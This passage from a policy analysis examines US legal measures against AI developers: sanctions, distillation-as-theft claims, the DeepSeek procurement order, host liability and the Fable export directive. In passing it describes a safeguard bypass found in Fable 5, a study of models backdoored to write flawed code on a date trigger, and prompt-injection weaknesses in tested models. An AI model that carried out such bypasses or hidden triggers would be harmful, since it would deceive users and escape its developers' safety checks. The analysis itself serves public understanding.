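- a ban on foreign exchange transactions under US jurisdiction
- a ban on bank transfers under US jurisdiction
- a ban on Americans buying significant amounts of the entities' shares or debt

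The other four measures add little to the first. OFAC put the entities on its "menu-based" list rather than its main list of blocked parties. A Chinese legal commentator argues in Huxiu's *VC机构奇绩被美国制裁* (2026) that this falls far short of full sanctions. That seems to understate the effect, since an American who can only import a company's goods is in nearly the same position as under full sanctions.

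OFAC issued two general licences the same day. One carries over permissions from its existing cyber sanctions. The other allows people to wind down dealings with MiraclePlus, its three related entities and certain companies they own until 12:01 a.m. Washington time on 19 January 2027. The second licence does not cover Ding's start-up, Zhisuan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

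The case against MiraclePlus is weaker than the case against Zhisuan. The State Department's case is that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, and the Chinese company register shows Ding as Zhisuan's only shareholder. But the court file contains an agreement dated 20 November 2023, under which the Phase II fund was to pay 5.026 million yuan for 7% of the company. The Huxiu commentator suggests that the parties may have signed the agreement but never completed it, which would be consistent with both the denial and the court file.

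The commentator also objects that the money cannot have supported Ding's thefts, because they began in May 2022, long before the agreement. The State Department could answer that stolen plans for a computing system earn nothing until somebody funds a business to use them. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on quite a broad definition of supporting a theft. MiraclePlus was not a party to Ding's trial and could not contest the accusation there.

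The government sanctioned Zhisuan for theft, regardless of whether it had published model weights. It also listed an investor in the start-up, which should worry open-weight developers. The 7% stake was far below the threshold in the Treasury's 50% rule, and under PAIPA the investor need not have known about the theft. If the government found that a developer had stolen trade secrets by distillation, it could make a similar case against the developer's investors.

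### Is distillation theft?

Treasury Secretary Bessent told Fox Business in July that if foreign models were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft", as SiliconANGLE reported. According to Just Security, White House science adviser Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, and had obtained advanced chips both directly and through computing clusters in Thailand. Moonshot denies the distillation. The chip accusation, even if true, is a matter for export controls and would not show that Moonshot stole a trade secret.

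It is hard to know how much copying took place. A lab has to pick out the suspicious requests from an enormous number of ordinary ones, which Kyle Chan of Brookings compares to finding needles in a haystack (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). The American labs also hold most of the relevant records, and they compete with the companies they accuse.

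Proof that Moonshot copied would not establish that copying made Kimi K3 good, and some people, including OpenAI's Dean Ball, doubt that it did. The billions of tokens mentioned in the September advisory are a small share of a training run; even 15 billion would be about 0.1% of what Moonshot used for Kimi K2. The effect could still be large, because developers can use a strong model's worked solutions late in training, when a small number of good examples may improve a model a lot. But PAIPA requires a significant theft that threatens the country, and officials will have trouble showing that if they cannot say what the copied answers contributed.

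The legal question is whether there was a trade secret to steal. PAIPA uses the US criminal law definition of a trade secret, which is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A closed model's weights and training methods clearly fit. The model's answers are a harder case, because the lab sells them to anyone with an account. A developer that trains on them gets a model that behaves similarly, but never sees the weights. US civil law on trade secrets also expressly allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it.

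The government can reasonably reply that distillation resembles the copying in *Compulife v. Newman*. In that 2020 case, a federal appeals court ruled that copying a huge number of insurance quotes from a public website could amount to stealing the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The resemblance is stronger when a developer uses thousands of fake accounts to get around a lab's blocks, because civil trade-secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret.

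The case for theft looks fairly strong against a developer that used false identities on a large scale, but weak against a paying customer who used a real name and broke the terms of service, which is normally a breach of contract. Zhisuan is a weak precedent for either case, because the government could rely there on a jury's verdict about stolen documents.

### A bill written for distillation

Huizenga's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* would avoid the argument about trade secrets. It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised querying of a closed American model to build or improve another model, if the querying gets around access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that forbid training on the model's answers. A breach of contract alone would therefore qualify. Officials could infer a developer's purpose from the volume and timing of its requests or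 its use of coordinated accounts. Training that follows the owner's terms is exempt.

The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to assess which foreign companies had carried out such attacks and who had sold them fraudulent accounts. The department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The committee that runs the Entity List would have to vote on adding attackers and their majority-owned affiliates, but could reject them. The President could, but would not have to, block attackers' property under IEEPA.

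The bill's public list covers attacks from the past year, and its compulsory vote covers companies identified after the first assessment. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, any copying of Fable 5 by Moonshot before July 2026 would probably be too old for the list and would not by itself trigger the vote. It could still appear in the first assessment, and the President could block Moonshot on that basis.

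The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill unanimously in April 2026. Bill Huizenga, its Republican sponsor, offered it again in June as an amendment to a larger House bill. The measure does not appear to have become law by early December. Chan thought in April that President Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before a planned summit.

### Are weights informational materials?

The main legal obstacle to blocking an open-weight model is the Berman Amendment of 1988, which Congress widened in 1994. It bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, trade in "information or informational materials". Great Lakes Customs Law's *Trump Tariff Exemption* lists the statute's examples, which include publications, films, photographs, artworks and CD-ROMs, so an American may buy a novel from a sanctioned country.

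The exemption would probably also limit blocking under PAIPA and the model theft bill, since both rely on IEEPA for that power. PAIPA's separate measures on bank transfers and foreign exchange do not mention IEEPA, so the government could argue that the exemption does not cover them.

People who think weights qualify as informational materials can point out that the statute's list is open-ended and already includes CD-ROMs, which often held software. An open-weight model is a file of numbers that anyone may copy, study and discuss. Being public also helps somewhat, because the Treasury definition discussed in *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306* excludes certain items that are not publicly available. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that even a closed model and its outputs are arguably informational materials. A company made this argument in a June 2026 lawsuit challenging the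 Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's models.

The argument against protecting weights under the statute is that people use them to do things rather than read them. A company downloads a file of 2.8 trillion numbers so that a computer will write code or answer customers, which makes the file more like a machine than a publication. Most of the statute's examples are things that people read, watch or listen to, and a court might well decide that Congress meant to protect only that kind of material.

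The closest rulings come from 2020, when President Trump used IEEPA against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the TikTok restrictions. Both found that the videos people shared on the app were informational materials, which IEEPA exempts, and that banning downloads or hosting would regulate them indirectly. The government had argued that it was regulating only business dealings between companies. A judge in San Francisco blocked the WeChat restrictions on free-speech grounds, without relying on the exemption. President Biden withdrew both orders in 2021, before any appeals court settled the question.

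The TikTok rulings help open-weight developers less than they might seem to. The judges protected videos that people had already made, and TikTok's software benefited because it carried them. Kimi K3 instead generates new text when a user asks for it, and the Treasury has long limited the exemption to material that already exists. A developer would have to persuade a court that the weights themselves are informational material. If it succeeded, the ban on indirect regulation would make it hard for the government to get around the exemption by forbidding Americans to host the file.

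The exemption seems to cover published weights, mainly because the statute's wording is so broad, but the question is close and no court is known to have decided it. The exemption would not protect the developer's bank accounts, technical support or API. It also limits only the President's powers under IEEPA and similar authority, so Congress can still pass a separate law, as it did against TikTok in 2024.

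### Is a published file anybody's property?

IEEPA lets the President block property, but under a second argument, a published model no longer counts as the developer's property. This argument comes from a case about Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. OFAC blocked Tornado Cash in 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. Part of the service consisted of programs that nobody, including the people who wrote them, could change or switch off. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that OFAC could not block those programs. The court reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that nobody could own these programs because nobody could stop others from using them. OFAC took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list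 in March 2025.

Once Moonshot has published K3's weights, it cannot delete copies on other people's computers or stop the owners from running them. But it still has legal claims, because K3's licence sets terms for some commercial users and Moonshot could sue a user who broke them. OFAC could argue that this gives Moonshot "any interest" in the copies, which is all that IEEPA requires.

The strength of that argument depends partly on copyright. If Moonshot holds a copyright in the weights, it keeps a property right in every copy. Whether it holds one is uncertain, because a training program sets the numbers and US copyright law protects only human authorship. Without a copyright, the licence may be only a contract, and someone who got the file from a friend and never agreed to the terms might have no legal tie to Moonshot. Americans who use weights from a developer that asks for nothing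 in return have a better defence than Moonshot's American users.

The Tornado Cash ruling binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It also would not protect Moonshot itself, because Moonshot is a company with money, contracts and staff, and OFAC could block it as it does other companies.

### If the Treasury blocked Moonshot

According to Just Security, the $20 million revenue threshold in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 applies to a host's total revenue, so a large cloud provider needs a separate agreement with Moonshot even if it earns almost nothing from K3. A bank that runs K3 for its own staff would not need one, whatever its revenue, because it does not sell access to models.

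The table assumes that the Treasury has blocked Moonshot and has not issued a general licence.

| What an American company does | What Moonshot receives | Best legal argument for the company | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads K3 for free and runs it | Nothing | The weights are informational materials, or are not Moonshot's property | Uncertain, but a fairly strong case |
| Sells access to K3, with revenue of $15 million | Nothing | The same | Uncertain, and riskier because it is a business built on the model |
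| Sells access to K3, with revenue of $500 million | A signed agreement and probably a fee | The fee pays for existing informational materials | Probably forbidden |
| Sends requests to Moonshot's API | Payment and the text of each request | Very little, since Moonshot is providing a service | Forbidden |

Large hosts would be in the most awkward position, because Moonshot's licence requires them to have an agreement before offering K3, and the sanctions would forbid them to make one. A host that already had an agreement would have to put any money it owed Moonshot into a frozen account. If it stopped paying but kept offering K3, it would break the licence, and OFAC might still accuse it of dealing in Moonshot's property. Most large hosts would surely drop the model.

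The host's best hope would be the Berman Amendment, which lets Americans pay a blocked publisher for a finished book. If model weights also qualify, a fee for the existing K3 file might be legal. A fee for engineering help or early access to the next version would not be, because the exemption does not cover services or works that do not exist yet. A hosting agreement might well combine these fees in one payment, which the host's bank could refuse to send.

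Blocking sanctions on Moonshot would most clearly cover its API, because anyone who sends a request is asking a blocked company to perform a service. Harvard Law Review notes that US sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services. Offering the API for free would not avoid the sanctions, since Americans are also barred from accepting services from a blocked company.

OFAC could remove much of the uncertainty with a general licence. It could give hosts three months to move their customers to another model, as long as it gave MiraclePlus's partners. It could also permit Americans to keep using weights that Moonshot had already published, so that the sanctions cut off Moonshot's income without leaving users unsure whether the copies on their own computers were legal.

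## Supply-chain bans and procurement exclusions

The Entity List restricts what other companies may send to a developer, while supply-chain bans and procurement exclusions restrict the people who use its models and the hosts that supply them. A government can enforce these restrictions without the developer's cooperation because the agencies and companies that have to comply are under its own jurisdiction. It can also apply them to models that are already public. For example, an agency can delete its copy of DeepSeek's weights even though nobody can recall the copies already released.

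In the United States, FASCSA orders control what federal agencies buy and run. The ICTS rules can go further and bar private companies from dealing in a technology. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commerce Department had used them against an AI model.

### The order on DeepSeek

In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to stop using products from Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. FASCSA, which Congress passed the following year, grew out of that directive, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The law created a council to identify risky suppliers. An official from the White House budget office chairs it, and six other departments and agencies have seats, according to the 2021 rule on GovInfo. The council consults the intelligence agencies about a supplier and sends its analysis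 to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence. That official decides whether to issue an order, according to National Law Review.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the DeepSeek order after a recommendation from this council. The copy in the Federal Register has a release date of 24 July 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), but the government did not publish it until 20 October. (Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, gives the date as 26 June, which seems to be a mistake.)

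The order requires federal civilian agencies to exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from procurement, including from approved-product lists and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove DeepSeek products from their systems or request an exception. The order does not apply to national security systems.

Most of Mullin's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. Its servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence agencies broad access to private companies' infrastructure. Anyone who opens an account gives the company personal information, and officials who type prompts into the apps may send government data to China. These are good reasons to keep the app off an official's phone, but they don't apply to an agency that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines.

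Only one of the reasons clearly covers that case, that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." The evidence for it looks thin. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an AI-written audit of the text, found that the only research cited for this claim is a study of DeepSeek's iPhone app, and that the text does not refer to the government's own evaluations of DeepSeek models. That omission is odd, because CAISI's tests of Chinese models found real weaknesses, including a greater susceptibility to prompt injection. Weights in the usual file format are only numbers, so ordinary malware would have to be in the accompanying code. A model that writes insecure code or follows planted instructions is the more realistic worry.

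Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. They had to give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function, and describe any other ways of reducing the risk. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, decides each request. Counted from 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. The agencies presumably received the order in July, but a supplier that first learned in October that the order covered its product was too late to ask an agency to request an exception.

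The first public FASCSA order had a similar delay. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued it against Acronis, a Swiss security company, on 15 September 2025. But Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* reproduces the official entry, which has a start date of 11 July.

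FASCSA orders can also bind government contractors. According to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a contractor may not "provide or use" a barred supplier's products in performing a contract, and must keep checking the government's contracting website for new orders. Under the regulation on eCFR, companies that do no federal work do not have to remove anything. A cloud company can therefore keep DeepSeek's models in its commercial catalogue and leave them out of the one it offers to agencies.

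DeepSeek's main legal remedy is to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. Its chances look poor because that court read the statute broadly when it upheld the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

### How far "developed using" reaches

The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations." The Stochastic Parrot found that the six-page order never defines "implementations" or uses the word "weights". The Korea Times describes the covered products as "using" DeepSeek implementations, which is narrower, because a company can use DeepSeek to develop a product that contains no DeepSeek model.

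| Product that an agency might buy | Does it contain DeepSeek's weights? | Likely position under the order |
|---|---|---|
| A DeepSeek model on an American cloud | Yes | Covered |
| A fine-tuned copy under another name | Yes, in altered form | Covered |
| A different model trained partly on DeepSeek's answers | No | Uncertain |
| A payroll program with some code that DeepSeek wrote | No | Covered if read literally, but probably not what the department meant |

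Fine-tuned copies are the easiest case. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. The model sends no data to China, but its weights are still mostly DeepSeek's. Any flaw that the retraining missed remains, so it makes sense for the order to cover it.

A model trained on DeepSeek's answers is a harder case. Suppose an American start-up trains its own model and takes 2% of the training examples from DeepSeek. The start-up has developed its product using DeepSeek in the ordinary sense of the words, although the product contains none of DeepSeek's weights. This raises some concern because a model trained on another model's answers can acquire that model's flaws, such as a tendency to write insecure code. The effect is probably small at 2%, but the order has no minimum. An agency is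 also unlikely to discover the connection unless the start-up discloses it.

The phrase applies most naturally to code that DeepSeek wrote, because people normally speak of developing software using a tool. On that reading, an agency would have to ask every software supplier which AI models its programmers had used. The contract clause settles part of the problem, because a contractor's programmer who uses DeepSeek to write code for an agency is using a barred product in performing the contract, whether or not the code itself is barred. But the clause doesn't clearly cover a payroll program that a company wrote with DeepSeek for all its customers in 2025 and later sold to the government.

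Congress used clearer wording for computer chips. A proposed rule described in Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would bar agencies from buying electronics that "include" chips from three Chinese manufacturers. An inspector can check for a chip by opening the device, whereas checking what a product was "developed using" requires knowing its history. The chip rule would not take effect until December 2027, which would give suppliers time to check their parts.

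Homeland Security could remove most of the doubt by limiting the phrase to products that contain DeepSeek's weights, original or modified, or that send data to DeepSeek. If it is also worried about insecure code, it could require suppliers to test the code, which they should do whichever model wrote it.

### Other bans on government use

Several governments restricted DeepSeek before Homeland Security did. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Pentagon offices and some states were among the first to act, within weeks of DeepSeek-R1's release. Virginia's reasons for its ban included DeepSeek's unencrypted data transmission and failure to block harmful prompts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*.

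Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* summarises a bill in Congress that targets applications from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from companies it owns. The House of Representatives' *Federal Acquisition Security Council Improvement Act of 2026* (2026) would change the law on that council. An earlier measure for the intelligence agencies requires the Director of National Intelligence to write the removal standards, according to ETO, the research group that maintains the AGORA archive.

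| Measure | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban for US intelligence agencies | The DeepSeek application and its successors on national security systems, with exceptions for national security work and research | Congress passed a law on this in December 2025 |
| Bill on executive agencies | The DeepSeek application and its successors, with removal standards due within 60 days | No sign of passage by early December 2026 |
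| Council improvement bill | Adds "sources of concern" and "designated orders" to the FASCSA statute | Draft from January 2026, with no sign of passage |
| Texas, New York and Virginia | State devices, and in Virginia state networks too | Adopted in early 2025 |
| Georgia and Kansas | Similar limits on state use | Bills in February 2025 |
| South Korea | Government computers | Restricted in February 2025 |
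| Australia | Government systems and devices | Ordered in February 2025 |
| Italy | DeepSeek's processing of Italian residents' data | Ordered by the privacy regulator in January 2025 |

Most of these measures target the DeepSeek app, and several would be hard to apply to weights. A ban on the app probably doesn't cover a Texas official's use of an American product with a DeepSeek model inside. The Homeland Security order does cover such products, but it applies only to federal civilian agencies. Italy's order is unusual because it protects the public, but it concerns data that DeepSeek collects, so Italians can still run the weights at home.

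Agencies can also restrict models through contract terms, without naming specific developers. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, issued AI terms in October 2026 that it can use before making a formal rule. Such terms could require suppliers to disclose which model their products run on, which would help agencies comply with the DeepSeek order.

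### Banning a model from the private market

The information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and a 2019 executive order. The Commerce Department can prohibit a transaction if a company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction designed, developed or supplied the technology, and the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. The August plan in Just Security suggests two precedents for applying the rules to hosting, one that named a company and one that covered a category of technology.

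The Commerce Department's ban on Kaspersky is a precedent for an order against a company. It barred new sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software from 20 July 2024 and updates from 29 September. Existing users could legally keep the software, but an antivirus program soon becomes useless without updates. A similar order on Moonshot might forbid American companies to offer its models for download, run them for customers or pass requests to its API. It could give hosts 90 days to move their customers. Companies with their own copies of Kimi K3 could keep using them, and the copies would work as well as before.

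The department could easily show that Moonshot is subject to Chinese jurisdiction, but it would have more trouble showing that hosting K3 is dangerous. Its case against Kaspersky depended on Russian law and the software's deep access to users' machines. The same argument applies to Moonshot's API, because Moonshot receives every request and can change the model at any time. It applies poorly to a copy of K3 on Amazon's machines, where Moonshot receives no customer data and cannot alter the file. Just Security proposes relying on a developer's ties to Chinese security services. Such ties might explain why someone would plant a flaw in the weights, but the department would still need evidence that the weights were unsafe.

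The precedent for restricting a whole category of companies is the connected-vehicle rule of January 2025, which covers certain software and hardware from any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A similar rule for AI might bar cloud companies and coding platforms from hosting a model for federal contractors or operators of critical infrastructure if the model came from a developer under Chinese jurisdiction and failed a published security test. The test results would determine which models the rule covered and for which uses. Coding platforms would matter because, according to Just Security, Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from Z.ai and may send them large amounts of proprietary American code. If the test measured dangerous capabilities, the rule would be the first American measure to restrict open-weight developers by risk threshold.

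The vehicle rule exempts software from before 17 March 2026 unless a Chinese or Russian company keeps altering it. A similar exemption would suit AI models, since the government could leave existing copies alone and apply the rule to new releases. The vehicle rule also exempts most open-source software, defined as software whose human-readable source code is fully available. Weights are not human-readable, so lawyers could argue either way about whether this wording would exempt an open-weight model. The drafters of an AI rule would have to settle this explicitly, or the rule might not cover the models that prompted it.

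### What a court would want to see

Companies can challenge an ICTS decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, but not an Entity List decision. Judges usually defer to the government on national security, but they expect facts that support the particular restriction. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington suspended the Pentagon's listing of the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The judge found the Pentagon's main evidence inadequate, which was Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder. The Pentagon later agreed to remove the company from the list.

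The most useful evidence for a ban on hosting K3 would be a test of the weights as an American host would run them. Evaluators should run American models through the same test. If an American model writes insecure code just as often, the government is objecting to K3's origin and should have to defend that openly. The government should also explain why a warning or a limit on sensitive uses would not be enough. A category rule has an advantage because the department would normally publish a draft and take comments first, which would show it the weaknesses in its case before a judge reviewed it.

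Even with good test results, a host could still argue that the Berman Amendment protects published weights, because the ICTS power comes from IEEPA. A rule that covered only Chinese APIs would be much safer legally and have the best supporting evidence. But it would leave American companies free to host the weights, which many supporters of a ban want to stop.

### Making hosts liable

An executive order that the White House shelved in 2025 would have required American hosts of Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for a breach, without banning the models outright.

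The order would have reversed the usual arrangement, in which the customer bears most of the risk. Just Security reports that Microsoft, which once said it had tested DeepSeek-R1, now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft." These include open-weight Chinese models, whose safety the customer has to assess. Amazon and Google have never publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model. The argument for making hosts liable is that a large host can test a model much more easily than a small business can, and would have a strong reason to do so if it had to pay for failures.

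No host could honestly guarantee that a model has no backdoor. Testing can find a backdoor but can't rule one out, because the trigger could be any phrase or date. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

Liability could also have the effect of a ban, even if the risk were small. Suppose a cloud company earns $5 million a year in profit from hosting a Chinese model, and a serious breach would cost it $500 million. A 1% yearly chance of a breach would cancel that profit. But if the company dropped the model, most customers would probably switch to another one on the same cloud. If the company could keep $4 million of the profit that way, hosting the Chinese model adds only $1 million a year, and a 0.2% yearly chance of a breach would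 cancel it. The company has no reliable way to tell 0.2% from 0.02%, so its lawyers would probably advise it to drop the model.

A small host with few assets, by contrast, might accept the liability knowing that it could never pay $500 million. The order might therefore have moved Chinese models from large clouds to hosts with weaker security and no money to compensate anyone. The government could require insurance, but an insurer would have the same difficulty estimating the risk.

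A milder rule would make a host liable only if it skipped a published test or ignored a flaw it knew about. The host could then limit its liability by running the test and addressing known flaws, and some large cloud providers would probably keep offering the models. The government would have to publish the test first and update it as new models came out.

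## Restricting American developers and their models

Most of the measures in use against Chinese developers would not work on an American one. Blocking property under IEEPA requires a foreign interest in it, and a company owned mostly by Americans involves little foreign interest. PAIPA, the ICTS rules and the Entity List are also aimed at foreign parties. An American company can also claim due process under the Fifth Amendment, which a Chinese company with no presence in the United States generally can't do. Due process normally means notice and a chance to respond before the government acts.

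The government can still require a licence for what an American developer sends to foreigners, and it can refuse to buy the developer's products. It would probably need a new law to do much more than that. In 2026 the Trump administration used both powers against Anthropic. Anthropic does not publish its weights, but the two disputes are the best available guide to what an American open-weight developer could expect.

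### The Fable and Mythos directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners that defend computer systems. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version. The requirement applied to anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they lived, including Anthropic employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and announced this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

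Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without a published rule or public comment. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this one had no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). Adding a Chinese company to the Entity List requires a committee vote, so in this respect Anthropic had less protection against a hasty decision than Z.ai did.

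The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company later tested on the same material could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk, because people could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Kessler said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but Lutnick's letter gave no details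 of the danger.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, and a list of trusted organisations and their foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic had also promised the government computing power for research and earlier access to future models.

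Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington, according to The Next Web (2026). It asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. No ruling is publicly known. The government can now argue that lifting the controls left nothing to decide, so the courts may never settle whether the directive was legal.

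This is the closest the United States has come to restricting a particular model because officials thought it too dangerous. But Lutnick did not apply a published threshold, and Anthropic ran the model on servers it could switch off.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department treated foreign use of Fable 5 as an export, even though users never receive the weights. For foreigners inside the United States, it relied on the idea of a "deemed export", which is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the country.

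BIS's past positions mostly count against this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. All three were still on BIS's website in June. In January, the House passed a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that members thought the agency lacked that power.

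The government's best reply is probably that access makes distillation possible, which might transfer some of the technology. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can recover something like the original source code from object code, yet BIS excludes object code from its deemed-export rule. BIS would have to explain why slow, imperfect copying matters for AI models but not for ordinary software.

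Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, that some of a model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That might justify blocking those answers, or the whole model if Anthropic's filters could not stop them. But Lutnick's letter named the models without identifying any controlled items. One of the two rules it relied on also concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, while the ban applied equally to people elsewhere, such as a lawyer in Toronto.

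The department's claim of authority over hosted models therefore looks weak under present law, at least as a basis for banning all foreign use. Congress could give BIS that authority.

### How the argument changes for published weights

The government's case is much stronger for weights. Anyone who receives them has the whole model, and Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export controls. BIS could plausibly require a licence before an American lab sent unpublished weights to a researcher in Paris or let a foreign employee in California access them. The second restriction would hurt the labs because they depend on foreign researchers, including some who would be fixing the problems that worry the government.

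Publication complicates this, because the rules exclude published software. If BIS sends a letter on Thursday to an American company that plans to upload its weights on Friday, the licence requirement can apply because the file is still unpublished. The company would argue that the upload is publication and therefore excluded. BIS would call it an export to everyone abroad who could download the file.

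BIS could try to settle the point with a new rule, since it already applies export controls to some published encryption software. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control based on the technical features that make a model worrying, so that all developers would know the threshold. If BIS extended that control to publishing weights, it would be the first US rule to restrict open weights by risk threshold. Developers could at least prepare for a published rule, which Anthropic could not do for a private letter.

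BIS would have to send its letter before the developer published the weights. Anthropic complied within hours of a letter that arrived three days after release, but a company that had already published its weights by then could only hold back the next version. BIS also could not send a useful letter to Moonshot, which exports nothing from the United States when it publishes a model in China. A control on publication would therefore mainly stop American open-weight developers.

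### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The other dispute began as a contract negotiation. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that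 no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation came on 3 March, under two statutes.

Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the stated grounds in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the company's demands and "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press made it untrustworthy. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this evidence. On the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael was still exchanging contract language with its chief executive and wrote that they were "very close here."

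Hegseth's announcement, read literally, would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. The Justice Department later described the designation much more narrowly, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The department said contractors could keep using Claude for other customers and could even use it to write software for a military system. Its statements on software concerned only the designation under the older of the two statutes. They still contrast with the DeepSeek order, whose words "developed using" could cover a program simply because DeepSeek wrote part of it.

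### Two courts, two statutes

The older statute, section 3252 of the military code, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process. She set aside the designation under section 3252 and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

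FASCSA, the statute behind the DeepSeek order, has a broader definition, and challenges under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Under this reading, a supplier can be a risk if it designs a product to refuse to do something, even openly and for good reasons. The majority accepted that Anthropic may have no hidden switch in existing copies, but reasoned that the department will need new versions and that Anthropic trains each one.

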